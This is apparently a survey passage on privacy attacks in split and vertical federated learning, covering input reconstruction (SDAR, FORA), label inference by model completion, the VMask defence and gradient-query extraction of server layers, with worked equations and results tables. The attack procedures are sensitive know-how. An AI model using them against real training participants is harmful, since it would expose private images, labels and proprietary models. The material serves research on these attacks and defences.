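In a two-part split, the server gives the labels to the decoder and both discriminators, so d₁ compares examples of the same class, such as cats with cats.

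### Reconstruction quality

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tested FORA on two clients. One trained MobileNet on CIFAR-10, and the server had 5,000 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but different photographs. The other trained ResNet-18 to recognise smiles in CelebA, and the server had 10,000 faces from FFHQ. The table gives the structural similarity of the reconstructions at four successively deeper cuts.

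| Cut | CIFAR-10: UnSplit | PCAT | FORA | CelebA: UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.926 | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.170 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.291 | 0.622 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| 4 | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.030 | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.192 |

FORA did best everywhere except at the deepest CIFAR-10 cut, where all three attacks failed. PCAT had labelled images from the client's own training set, which should have helped it, but on CIFAR-10 it had only 2,500 of them, half as many images as FORA had. At the second CIFAR-10 cut, FORA's reconstructions were about as good as those from hijacking, which a gradient detector stopped early.

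Zhu and colleagues argued that earlier attacks had been tested on clients with shallow, unusually wide layers, so they tested SDAR on a harder target: ResNet-20, a narrow network with nine blocks. At split level 7, the client holds seven blocks and about 46% of the weights. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, including figures from the longer version of the paper.

| Level | Two-part error: SDAR | PCAT | U-shaped error: SDAR | PCAT | Labels recovered: SDAR | PCAT |
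|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0085 | 0.0387 | 98.61% | 88.66% |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 | 0.0120 | 0.0665 | 98.49% | 58.11% |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 | 0.0138 | 0.0791 | 98.15% | 21.34% |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0247 | 0.0947 | 98.71% | 15.45% |

The errors are mean squared errors for pixel values from 0 to 1. A plain grey picture would score roughly 0.06, and PCAT's images at the deeper U-shaped cuts had higher errors than that. SDAR's error stayed below 0.025 in both arrangements. UnSplit scored about 0.067 at every level of the two-part split, and took almost two hours per batch at level 7, compared with 0.17 seconds for training with SDAR.

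PCAT's code was not public at the time, so Zhu and colleagues wrote their own version from its description. They gave it the same auxiliary data and substitute architecture as SDAR.

### Which parts of SDAR matter

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the attack at level 7 of the two-part split.

| Version | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Full SDAR | 0.0212 |
| No labels for the decoder or discriminators | 0.0229 |
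| No image discriminator d₂ | 0.0234 |
| No activation discriminator d₁ | 0.0579 |
| Neither discriminator | 0.0607 |

Adding the discriminator d₁ alone gives about 94% of the improvement from using both discriminators, so matching the distribution of activations matters far more than making the reconstructions look realistic.

Giving the labels to the discriminators and decoder helps only slightly. This may be because the classification loss already uses the labels. If the substitute's activations match the overall distribution of the client's, and f₂ classifies both correctly, the distributions for each class must also match.

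The table has no version that keeps d₁ but drops the classification loss, so it does not show how much the server's layers contribute. FORA succeeds without those layers, but it was tested on different networks. Cihangiroglu and colleagues later reran both attacks and called SDAR the state of the art among passive attacks, but they also used different cuts and measures for the two.

### Recovering labels in a U-shaped split

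In a U-shaped split, SDAR trains a second substitute, f̃_top, for the client's last layers and uses it to guess private labels the same way PCAT does.

Zhu and colleagues found that f̃_top easily overfits the auxiliary data. To counter this, they gave each auxiliary label a 10 to 40% chance of being replaced with one drawn at random from all the classes. Without this step, label accuracy dropped sharply at level 7, in the worst case to nearly zero.

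Accuracy far below chance suggests a systematic mistake. The substitute for the first layers could map cat images to the client's activations for dogs, and f̃_top could learn to label those activations "cat". The combined network would then classify auxiliary images correctly but mislabel the client's images, just as substitute A would pass in the brightness example if the last layer were reversed.

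PCAT's results fit this explanation. On PlainNet-20, a version of the network without shortcut connections, PCAT's label accuracy at level 4 averaged 42% over five runs with a standard deviation of 46 points, so most runs must have been either largely right or almost entirely wrong. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, which could also lead a substitute to the wrong assignment. It's less clear why random labels would prevent that.

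Label recovery was harder with more classes. At level 7, SDAR recovered 73.83% of labels on CIFAR-100 and 37.19% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

### Smaller and less similar auxiliary data

SDAR's server started with as many images as the client. With a twentieth as many, SDAR's error at level 7 rose from 0.0212 to 0.0297, still about half of PCAT's error with the full number of images. FORA's reconstructions hardly changed when the server had half its usual number of images, and were slightly worse with a fifth (1,000 images for CIFAR-10).

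Both attacks did moderately worse when the server's data lacked some of the client's classes. On CIFAR-100, removing 10 of the 100 classes from the server's data raised SDAR's error from 0.0220 to 0.0329. On CIFAR-10, FORA's similarity score fell from 0.830 to 0.768 when the server had no pictures of animals, and to 0.732 when it had only animals. Unlike FORA, SDAR cannot use auxiliary classes that the client's task lacks, because f₂ has no output for them.

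Differences in how the images were taken can matter more. FORA's score rose from 0.476 to 0.777 when its server had faces from CelebA itself instead of FFHQ. The equivalent change made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* suggests that face collections differ in sampling and alignment.

Matching distributions can cause errors in such cases. Suppose the server's images in the brightness example range from 2 to 5 and the client's from 1 to 4. A substitute that subtracts 1 from every brightness matches the client's distribution perfectly but is wrong for every image. SDAR's classification loss might correct some of these errors, but Zhu and colleagues took the client's and server's images from the same datasets, so their experiments don't test this.

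SDAR's error rose from 0.0300 to 0.0419 when ten clients took turns, each with its own 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

### Depth, width and architecture

Zhu and colleagues also tried giving the client more layers. At level 9, the client held every convolution and left the server 650 weights. SDAR's error was higher than at level 7 but still falling when the experiment ended. With so little of the network on the server, the attack must rely mostly on the activations.

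Narrower client layers gave better protection on CIFAR-100, where halving the number of filters in each layer made the reconstructions worse and doubling it made them better. A standard client at level 7 sends 4,096 values for an image of 3,072 values, and halving the filters reduces the output to 2,048. Adding weights to a client can therefore make its inputs easier to recover if the added weights also widen the output at the cut.

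The server does not need to copy the client's design. Using a substitute without the client's shortcut connections raised SDAR's error at level 7 only from 0.0212 to 0.0258. FORA performed about equally well with substitutes built from three different kinds of block.

### Defences

The table gives the client's accuracy and the SSIM of FORA's reconstructions at the second cut under three defences.

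| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy | SSIM | CelebA: accuracy | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.25% | 0.830 | 91.91% | 0.476 |
| Distance correlation penalty, α = 0.8 | 69.72% | 0.563 | 91.93% | 0.266 |
| Noise in the gradients, ε = 10 | 61.93% | 0.621 | 91.41% | 0.435 |
| Noise in the activations, scale 2 | 73.14% | 0.583 | 92.40% | 0.140 |
| Noise in the activations, scale 5 | 70.62% | 0.394 | – | – |

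*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* describes the effect of all three defenses as limited. That is fair for gradient noise, which lowered the client's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 9 points. Adding noise to the activations worked much better. It cut the similarity score by more than half on CIFAR-10 while lowering accuracy by 0.6 points, and by 70% on CelebA with no loss of accuracy. However, a server that added similar noise to its substitute's activations during training might recover some of the lost similarity.

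SDAR's server likewise adapts to the distance correlation penalty by applying it to its own substitute. On CIFAR-100, a penalty weight of 0.4 nearly doubled the attack's error, from 0.0220 to 0.0414, and lowered the client's training accuracy from 96.3% to 94.3%. Zhu and colleagues reject the defence because reconstructed images remained recognisable even at a weight of 0.8, which lowered training accuracy to 74.6%. Dropout at its highest setting raised the error only to 0.0250 and severely reduced the client's accuracy.

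The random projection that Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested against UnSplit worked better against SDAR and FORA. Sending 8 times fewer numbers lowered the similarity of SDAR's level 4 reconstructions from 0.832 to 0.524, and sending 32 times fewer lowered it by 58%. A measure of perceptual difference between FORA's images and the originals rose from 0.467 to 0.628. The client lost 3% to 6% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

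### How much of the client's function the substitutes copy

Neither paper reports how accurately f₂(f̃₁(x)) classifies new images, or how often it agrees with the original network. Only *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* directly compares the substitute's activations with the client's, at the second cut.

| | UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: mean squared error | 1.041 | 0.528 | 0.274 |
| CIFAR-10: cosine similarity | 0.200 | 0.592 | 0.810 |
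| CelebA: mean squared error | 50.773 | 1.353 | 0.753 |
| CelebA: cosine similarity | 0.333 | 0.480 | 0.778 |

Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, while FORA's 0.810 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees. Its substitute is therefore much closer to the client than PCAT's, but clearly not the same function. It may not be a better replacement for the client. Gao and Zhang's substitute reached 89.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images, as many as PCAT had in this comparison, although their client was a different network. Unlike PCAT, FORA never checks its substitute against f₂, so even a small error could matter if f₂ is sensitive to it.

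Good reconstructions provide some indirect evidence that the substitute matches the client image by image, at least in the features the decoder uses. The decoder learns only from the substitute's activations, but the experiments compare its output with the true private image, so a substitute that swapped images, like substitute B, would produce the wrong pictures. The substitute could still differ from the client in features that the decoder ignores and f₂ needs.

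SDAR's label results test only the substitute last layers, f̃_top, because the server feeds them the client's real activations. Even the 98.71% on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence than it appears that f̃_top copies the client's last layers, because training has by then largely sorted the client's images into ten groups, and f̃_top mainly has to label each group. On CIFAR-100, the two-part network classified 96.32% of its training images correctly. If the U-shaped network did as well, f̃_top disagreed with the client's last layers on at least 22% of those images.

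SDAR's substitute for the first layers probably classifies well, since it trains on PCAT's objective with an extra constraint. But in the main experiments the server had as many labelled images as the client, so it could have trained an equally good network by itself. Copying the client's layers would help more if the server had a twentieth of the data, or no labels, like FORA's server. Connecting each server's substitute to f₂ and measuring accuracy on held-out images would show whether either server could do without the client.

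## Model completion by a party without labels

In vertical federated learning, the hidden layers sit above the cut. A bank that contributes income data to a retailer's credit model runs a bottom model and receives cut gradients, while the retailer keeps the labels and the top model. In 2022, Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, showed that the bank can often do without the top model by adding new layers to its own bottom model. They called this model completion. (The Gradients Scrutinizer came from a different Fu and colleagues.)

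The attacker wants to learn the labels, such as which customers defaulted. UnSplit's label attack works only on examples for which the attacker receives gradients. With a completed model, the attacker can label anyone whose features it holds, including people outside the training set.

### New layers on a trained bottom model

Over thousands of training steps, the cut gradients train the bottom model to produce outputs from which the label is easier to predict. A party gets this improvement just by following the protocol. When training ends, it attaches a few layers with random weights, called the inference head, and trains the head and the bottom model together on a small number of labelled examples. Fu and colleagues used four per class on CIFAR-10, or 40 in total, compared with 50,000 training images.

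They suggest that a company could buy such labels from its own employees. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *LEA* that attacks of this kind are impractical because they need auxiliary data. The labels are probably harder to get for some tasks than for others. A bank knows which of its own borrowers defaulted, but it would have more trouble getting a few dozen confirmed diagnoses.

The attacker also has thousands of unlabelled examples, and it uses them through a semi-supervised method called MixMatch. One round goes as follows.

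1. The current model guesses class probabilities for a batch of unlabelled examples.
2. The attacker sharpens each guess by raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. With T = 0.8, a guess of (0.60, 0.40) becomes about (0.62, 0.38).
3. It blends random pairs of examples. For a weight w between 0.5 and 1, the new input is w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, and the new label is the same blend of the two labels.
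4. It updates the model to reduce L_X + 50·L_U, where L_X is the cross-entropy on blends dominated by labelled examples, and L_U is the squared error on the rest.

Sharpening pushes the model towards definite predictions, and blending tends to make those predictions change smoothly between examples. Together they let a few labels influence the predictions for many similar records. The standard method also flips and crops images, but Fu and colleagues left this out so that the attack would also work on tables of numbers. For text they used a related method, MixText.

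Model completion trains a substitute for the top model and does not recover its weights. The substitute matches the top model's function only loosely, because it uses only the attacker's features, while the top model takes the outputs of every party. In a sense this reverses PCAT, because the attacker trains new late layers to fit early layers it already has.

### What a few dozen labels achieved

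Fu and colleagues tested two-party training on six datasets. In five of them, each party held half of every picture, text or row of features. These five include Yahoo Answers, which contains questions on ten topics, and Criteo, which records whether people clicked on advertisements. The sixth, BHI, contains images of breast tissue with and without a common cancer, and each party held different image patches from the same patient.

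| | Labels known | Joint model, test | Passive attack, training records | Passive, test | Active attack, training records | Active, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 82.80% | 80.24% | 62.99% | 84.84% | 63.42% |
| CIFAR-100 (top five) | 400 | 75.11% | 62.67% | 43.19% | 67.32% | 47.00% |
| CINIC-10 | 40 | 73.69% | 72.06% | 54.40% | 78.18% | 59.95% |
| Yahoo Answers | 100 | 71.67% | 63.35% | 63.70% | 64.24% | 64.19% |
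| Criteo | 100 | 71.32% | 68.28% | 67.85% | 68.79% | 68.30% |
| BHI (F1 score) | 70 | 0.8340 | 0.7614 | 0.7519 | 0.7824 | 0.7673 |

For CIFAR-100, a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the model's five best guesses. The F1 score combines the share of predicted cancers that are real with the share of real cancers found, and it suits BHI because most patches are healthy. Seventy labels, compared with 69,181 training examples, were enough to reach an F1 score of 0.7614 on the training records.

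Fu and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with an untrained bottom model to find out how much the trained one contributed. They kept the architecture, the labels and the semi-supervised method the same.

| Labelled images | Trained bottom model, training images | Trained, test images | Untrained, training images | Untrained, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.54% | 52.35% | 11.57% | 11.38% |
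| 40 | 80.24% | 62.99% | 16.98% | 16.83% |
| 320 | 85.44% | 63.92% | 32.86% | 32.18% |

With one label per class, the trained bottom model gave twice the accuracy that an untrained one reached with 32 labels per class. But the untrained model, like PCAT's control, is a weak baseline, because an attacker could also start from a public image model or use the flips and crops that Fu and colleagues removed.

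With 40 labels, the attack was 17 points more accurate on images from the joint training set than on new ones. Most of that gap must come from the bottom model, because there is almost no gap when the bottom model is untrained. The bottom model seems to have memorised something about the private labels of particular images, in addition to learning generally useful features. The gap is absent for Yahoo Answers and small for Criteo and BHI, so the attack can work without this memorisation.

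An attacker needs a reasonable share of the features. On Criteo, an attacker with 12.5% of them learned almost nothing from the passive attack, but both the passive and active attacks exceeded 65% accuracy with more than 35%. When ten parties shared the BHI data, the active attack's F1 score was 0.6446, but it rose to 0.7638 when the attacker added two features that overlapped with other parties' data.

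### Making the joint model depend on the attacker

In the active version, the attacker trains its bottom model unusually fast, so that the model's outputs become useful before the other parties' do and the top model learns to rely on them. Simply raising the learning rate can make the weights overshoot and swing back and forth.

Fu and colleagues therefore scale each weight's step separately. Ordinary training with momentum keeps a running average v of the gradients for a weight. The attacker compares it with the value from the previous step, v_last, and computes

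r = 1 + v / v_last, limited to the range from 1 to 5

It then multiplies the step by r. If v and v_last are both 0.2, r is 2 and the step doubles. If v has changed sign, the weight is swinging, and r drops to 1. (The printed algorithm multiplies v_last by r where the description implies v. Taken literally, it could never reverse a weight's direction, so this is probably a misprint.)

The active attack beat the passive one on all six datasets, by 0.5 to 6 points on the training records. Heat maps of the pictures showed that the joint model relied more on the attacker's half. The label holder would struggle to detect the attack from accuracy alone, since the joint model's accuracy fell by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on BHI.

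Fu and colleagues also gave the honest party the same optimiser, and concluded that this is not an effective defence. It does not stop model completion, but with it the active attack scored lower on training records than the passive attack on CIFAR-100, Criteo and BHI.

### Four defences applied to the gradients

The label holder sends the attacker nothing during training except cut gradients, so Fu and colleagues tried four ways of degrading them:

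- adding random noise
- sending only the largest values
- an older method, privacy-preserving deep learning, which combines noise with sending a random selection of large values
- rounding each value to one of a few levels, which they call DiscreteSGD

None of these defenses stopped the active attack without badly damaging the joint model. On CIFAR-10, privacy-preserving deep learning reduced the attack's accuracy to about 25% but cut the joint model's accuracy from 81% to around 40%. DiscreteSGD did better, keeping the joint model at around 60%. On BHI, sending only the largest tenth of the gradients lowered the F1 scores of both the attack and the joint model by around 0.30. On Criteo, this kind of compression affected neither. A small amount of noise helped the attacker on CIFAR-10.

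These failures all occur because the label holder wants the other party's bottom model to produce useful outputs, which the attacker also needs.

Degrading the gradients works better as a defense in systems that add up the parties' outputs instead of using a trained top model. In these systems, as in UnSplit's label attack, the gradient has a negative entry only for the correct class, so the signs reveal the label. Reading them gave 100% accuracy on every dataset. A defense called privacy-preserving deep learning reduced this to 39% on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss to the joint model. The attacker could still use the recovered labels as a starting set for model completion, although some would be wrong.

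### Do bottom models learn labels or only features?

In 2026, critics of these attacks argued that their success is largely an illusion. They claimed that bottom models mainly learn to extract features, while the top model learns which features go with which label. On this view, model completion succeeds only because the classes in standard datasets match natural visual groups, such as the ten digits. To test this, they kept the data but changed the task, for instance to deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The joint model remained about as accurate, but model completion scores fell, from 93.90% to 18.66% on MNIST.

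The collapse comes mostly from how the critics computed the scores. A task with fewer classes is easier to guess, so they divided each accuracy by the accuracy of guessing on the new task and multiplied it by that of guessing on the original one:

score = accuracy ÷ (1/k) × (1/10) = accuracy × k/10

k is the number of classes in the new task, and the original task has ten. A perfect attack on a two-class task therefore scores 20%. The 18.66% corresponds to 93.3% accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones, almost the same as on the original task. The same arithmetic applies to CIFAR-10, where one of the new tasks merged the ten classes into five pairs, such as cats with dogs and cars with trucks.

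| | Classes | Guessing | Reported score | Actual accuracy | Share of the gap between guessing and perfection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 10 | 10% | 93.90% | 93.90% | 93% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 2 | 50% | 18.66% | 93.3% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 10 | 10% | 29.62% | 29.62% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, five pairs | 5 | 20% | 23.52% | 47.0% | 34% |

The last column corrects for guessing without lowering the ceiling. By that measure the attack became slightly weaker on MNIST and stronger on CIFAR-10.

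The remaining scores are harder to interpret because each conversion depends on k, but they show the same compression. MNIST's two intermediate tasks scored 47.07% and 27.26%. The task with the higher score must have had at least five classes, since a perfect attack on four would score 40%. If the tasks had five and three classes, the accuracies would be 94.1% and 90.9%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the scores fell from 64.53% to 31.76%, 19.86% and 14.53%. With five, three and two classes, the last three scores would be accuracies of 63.5%, 66.2% and 72.7%. After correcting for guessing, performance would still decline, from 61% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy to 45%, but by far less than the raw scores did.

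In the two-party results on these ten-class datasets, model completion never scored below 14%, while guessing scores 10%. The critics also write that performance sometimes fell below guessing, but in these results that is true only of a different attack, which clusters the bottom model's outputs and scored 9.56% on SVHN.

Their second piece of evidence is that mutual information between the data and the labels fell along with the scores. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty in the label. That limit is 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes and 1 bit for odd or even. Merging classes lowers the limit however well the features match the labels. It also lowers the highest possible rescaled score, so the two trends would agree even if every attack were perfect.

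### Label information cannot grow with depth

The critics offer a proof that the mutual information between a layer's output and the label increases from each layer to the next. This contradicts the data processing inequality, a standard theorem which holds that processing data cannot add information about something the processor does not see. If a layer computes T from an input X without access to the label Y, then

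I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Suppose X is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the label is whether X is odd. The input carries one bit of information about the label. If a layer outputs only whether X is greater than 2, its output carries none, and no later layer can restore the lost information.

The proof derives the opposite inequality by assuming that X reveals nothing more about Y once T is known. But this assumption means that the layer has lost no information about Y, so the two sides are equal. For the top model's layers, the proof cites the data processing inequality but writes it backwards. The idea is partly right in that the top model combines several parties' outputs, which together can carry more information than any single party's.

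The label can become easier to read with depth. A photograph of a cat determines the label "cat" as fully as any later layer does, but learning to read the label from raw pixels takes many examples. The control with the untrained bottom model fits this explanation. The attacker's half-images contained the same information in both cases, but the trained layers let the attacker use it with 10 labels instead of thousands. Calling the trained outputs "features" rather than "labels" matters little if an attacker can turn them into labels with so few labeled examples.

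### Moving the cut earlier

The critics' practical advice is sounder than their proof. They moved the cut towards the input, which gave the top model more layers and the bottom model fewer without changing the network's total size. They did not rescale these scores. The columns show the position of the cut, counted from the end of the network.

| Accuracy of model completion | 2nd from last | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
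|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.46% | 96.19% | 95.18% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.22% | 40.64% | 33.64% | 29.20% |
| CINIC-10 | 52.75% | 41.23% | 30.76% | 26.48% |
| SVHN | 83.94% | 81.04% | 73.53% | 64.53% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 79.82% | 78.49% | 75.39% | 64.65% |

The joint model's accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The critics report that moving the cut three layers earlier at least halved the clustering attack's accuracy on most datasets. Model completion lost about half its accuracy on CINIC-10, a third on CIFAR-10, and much less on the others. The effect also appeared in networks of different widths, depths and designs.

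Fu and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2022 and had also recommended a complex top model and simple bottom models. When the attacker's bottom model had only one of the network's 23 layers, the active attack on CIFAR-10 was about 18% accurate. On Criteo, where the whole network had six layers, the attack was still about 63% accurate with a one-layer bottom model, so an early cut protects labels much less when the task is simple.

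An early cut defends against model completion because it leaves the attacker with more untrained layers to fit from a few labels. It also makes the other party's inputs easier for the label holder to reconstruct, so the critics recommend balancing the two risks.

### VMask: hiding layers inside the attacker's own model

*VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the cut where it is and hides some of the bottom model's weights from the party that runs it. It uses secret sharing, which splits a number into random pieces that reveal nothing on their own. To share the number 7 using arithmetic modulo 100, one party could hold 82 and the other 25, since 82 + 25 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating. To multiply them, they must exchange messages and use random numbers prepared in advance. The two parties can therefore run and train a layer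 together although neither has its weights.

Sharing every layer is slow, so the label holder chooses which ones to hide, and this choice affects the accuracy of model completion. In a preliminary test on a ResNet-18 bottom model trained on CIFAR-10, model completion reached 50% accuracy when layers 1 and 2 were replaced with random values, but only 28% when layers 1 and 3 were replaced.

The label holder cannot see the attacker's gradients, so it estimates them with a shadow bottom model of the same design. It trains this model through its own top model on a small auxiliary dataset, typically 1% to 5% the size of the other party's data. Tan and colleagues took this procedure from PCAT, where one party uses it to attack the other, and used it for defence. After each pass through the data, the label holder takes these steps:

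1. It adds the size of each shadow layer's gradients to a running total, and ranks the layers by their totals.
2. It runs model completion against the shadow model and measures the accuracy.
3. If the accuracy exceeds a limit it has chosen, it replaces the top-ranked remaining layer with random values and tries again.
4. Once the accuracy is below the limit, it hides the corresponding layers of the real bottom model for the next pass.

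Tan and colleagues tested five kinds of bottom model on three datasets each. In the table, the attacker's advantage is the accuracy of model completion minus the accuracy of the same attack with an untrained bottom model, in points. Training time is the total time needed to reach a target accuracy on one of the datasets, compared with undefended training.

| Bottom model | Attacker's advantage, no defence | With VMask | Joint accuracy lost | Training time |
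|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 20.9 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 3.3× |
| LeNet-5 | 36.6 | −0.5 | 0.19 | 5.9× |
| VGG13 | 46.0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 19× |
| ResNet-18 | 44.4 | 3.4 | 0.34 | 21× |
| DistilBERT (text) | 28.5 | 8.1 | 0.09 | 1.8× |

This is a much better trade-off than the gradient defences gave. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack's success fell from 72.87% to 17.52%, while the joint model's accuracy went from 92.11% to 92.01%. In the same test, gradient noise left the attack's success at 71.29%.

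Tan and colleagues emphasise the 1.8-fold slowdown for DistilBERT and call the extra time marginal, but the slowdown was about twentyfold for the two large image models. They also report that VMask was up to 60,846 times faster than a cryptographic alternative. The alternative's training time is listed as 440 million seconds, or about 14 years, so the figure must be an extrapolation. VMask also left the attacker the largest advantage on DistilBERT. Hiding all of that model's layers removed the advantage and took 2.8 times as long as undefended training, so it may be the better choice there.

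### Can the attacker solve for the hidden layers?

VMask protects labels only if the hidden weights stay hidden, and the attacker sees a good deal of what goes through them. It knows each hidden layer's input and output. For a fully connected layer with weights W, inputs A and outputs C, it has the equations

C = WAᵀ

If a layer takes n numbers as input, the party without labels can solve for the layer's weights W once it has n independent inputs. Tan and colleagues reply that a batch smaller than n gives too few equations, and that equations from different batches cannot be combined because the weights change after every batch.

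That reply covers training but not inference. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, and an attacker would need only eight batches of 64 to recover a layer with 512 inputs, unless the parties also hide the layer's inputs and outputs. The defence may also be incomplete during training. If the attacker runs the next layer in the open, it can compute the gradient at the hidden layer's output. That gradient and the layer's input give the weight update, so the attacker could account for the changes and combine the batches.

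Convolutional layers look even more exposed. Under Tan and colleagues' condition for a single input channel, the weights are safe only if the filter is wider than (h + 2p + s)/(s + 1), where h is the width of the input, p the padding and s the step between positions. For an input 32 pixels wide, with a padding and step of 1, the filter would have to be more than 17 pixels wide, but VGG13's filters are 3 pixels wide. The low attack accuracies in the main experiments are for an attacker who runs model completion on the masked bottom model without first trying to solve for the masked weights.

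The guarantee also depends on the attacker following the protocol. Tan and colleagues note that an attacker who bypasses the masking step could expose the critical layers. They suggest distributing the software as a compiled program that hides its internal state, and eventually requiring zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party show that it followed the protocol without revealing its data.

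## Extracting the server's layers with gradient queries

A client in split federated learning has complete inputs and their labels, whereas the attacker in model completion had only part of each record and no labels of its own. The client also receives the client layers, f₁, averaged across all clients. It lacks only the server layers, f₂, and the server need not send it predictions during training. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, investigated whether such a client could still copy f₂.

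They assumed that the client knows the architecture of f₂ and the loss function, but not the weights. In a gradient query, the client sends an input with any label it likes, and the server returns the cut gradient. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) notes that these attacks depend heavily on getting the gradient of any labelled input. The bank in the credit example does not supply the labels, so it cannot choose them and cannot use most of the methods below.

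The client may want substitute layers, f̃₂, that are accurate enough to use or sell. It may also want them to have high fidelity, so that it can use them to design slightly altered inputs that fool the original layers.

### The five attacks

All five attacks connect f̃₂ to the known client layers and train only f̃₂. They differ in the data the client needs and in how it uses the gradients. ME stands for model extraction.

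| Attack | Data the client needs | Use of the returned gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | none | to alter individual images until the server assigns them a chosen label |
| GAN-ME | none | to train a generator that produces such images |
| GM-ME | labelled examples of a similar kind | as a target for the substitute's own gradients |
| Train-ME | some of the training data | none |
| SoftTrain-ME | some of the training data | to work out a "soft" label for each example |

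In Craft-ME, the client starts with random noise and picks a label, such as "cat". It sends the noise through f₁ and receives ∂L/∂z from the server. Since the client knows f₁, it can use the chain rule to calculate how each pixel affects the loss, then adjust the pixels to reduce the loss. After many queries, it has an image that the server confidently classifies as a cat, although a person might not recognize it as one. The client collects such images and trains f̃₂ on them. GAN-ME replaces the separate searches with a generator, a network that turns a random vector and a label into an image.

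GM-ME (gradient matching) trains f̃₂ so that, for the same activation and label, it produces the same cut gradient as the server:

minimise ‖ ∂L(f̃₂(z), y)/∂z − ∂L(f₂(z), y)/∂z ‖²

Train-ME is ordinary supervised learning. The client runs its m labelled examples through the known f₁ and trains new server layers on the results:

f̃₂ = argmin over g of (1/m) Σ CrossEntropy( g(f₁(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

SoftTrain-ME does the same with soft labels. A soft label such as "80% cat, 20% dog" reveals more about f₂ than "cat" does. The client derives it by comparing the gradients for the correct label with those for wrong ones.

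### One server layer

If the server holds only the final layer, subtraction is enough to recover it. Suppose the layer computes class scores Wz + b, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities p. As in UnSplit's label attack, the cut gradient for label y is

g_y = Wᵀ(p − e_y) = Wᵀp − w_y

Here e_y is a vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere, and w_y is the row of W for class y. The client sends the same activation z with two different labels. The prediction p does not depend on the label, so the term Wᵀp cancels:

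g₁ − g₂ = w₂ − w₁

Take three classes and two cut activations, with w₁ = (2, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, 3). Suppose that the server's prediction for some z is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then Wᵀp is (1.2, 0.9), and the client receives these gradients:

| Label sent | Cut gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.8, 0.9) |
| 2 | (1.2, −0.1) |
| 3 | (0.2, −2.1) |

Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (−2, 1), which is w₂ − w₁. Subtracting the third from the first gives (−1, 3), which is w₃ − w₁. The client can set the rows of its copy to (0, 0), (−2, 1) and (−1, 3). For the activation (1, 1), ignoring the constants b, the real layer's scores are 2, 1 and 4, and the copy's are 0, −1 and 2. Each of the copy's scores is lower by 2, so softmax gives the same probabilities for both.

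Gradient queries cannot detect a vector c added to every row of W, because it changes the gradient by c times the sum of the entries of p − e_y, which is always zero. The client therefore recovers the layer's function but not its exact weights.

The gradients also reveal the prediction that the server withheld. In the example, g₁ must equal p₂(w₂ − w₁) + p₃(w₃ − w₁), which gives two equations:

−2p₂ − p₃ = −0.8 and p₂ + 3p₃ = 0.9

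The solution is p₂ = 0.3 and p₃ = 0.2, so p₁ = 0.5. The client can then find the differences between the constants in b, because log(p₂/p₁) = (w₂ − w₁)·z + b₂ − b₁. With ten classes, ten gradients at a single activation are enough to recover the whole layer, provided the differences between rows are linearly independent.

The server's weights change after every training step, but the client can query the same weights with all ten copies of the activation z by putting them in one batch. Dropout would disturb the calculation by treating each copy differently. The server could also check for these queries by looking for identical activations that arrive with different labels.

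### Several nonlinear layers

Now suppose that the server has a hidden layer, so that the scores are W·ReLU(Az). Subtracting the gradients for two labels gives

g₁ − g₂ = Aᵀ D (w₂ − w₁)

D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active at z and a 0 for each inactive one. The client now gets the combined effect of all the active units rather than a row of any weight matrix, and it cannot separate their contributions at a single point. If the difference is (6, 4), for example, two active units might have contributed (6, 0) and (0, 4), or (5, 1) and (1, 3).

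The client can separate the units' contributions by moving z until one unit switches off. If the difference then changes from (6, 4) to (6, 0), that unit's contribution was (0, 4). *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output. The paper is about companies that publish gradients to explain their models' decisions, but g₁ − g₂ is also the gradient of a single output, the difference between two class scores.

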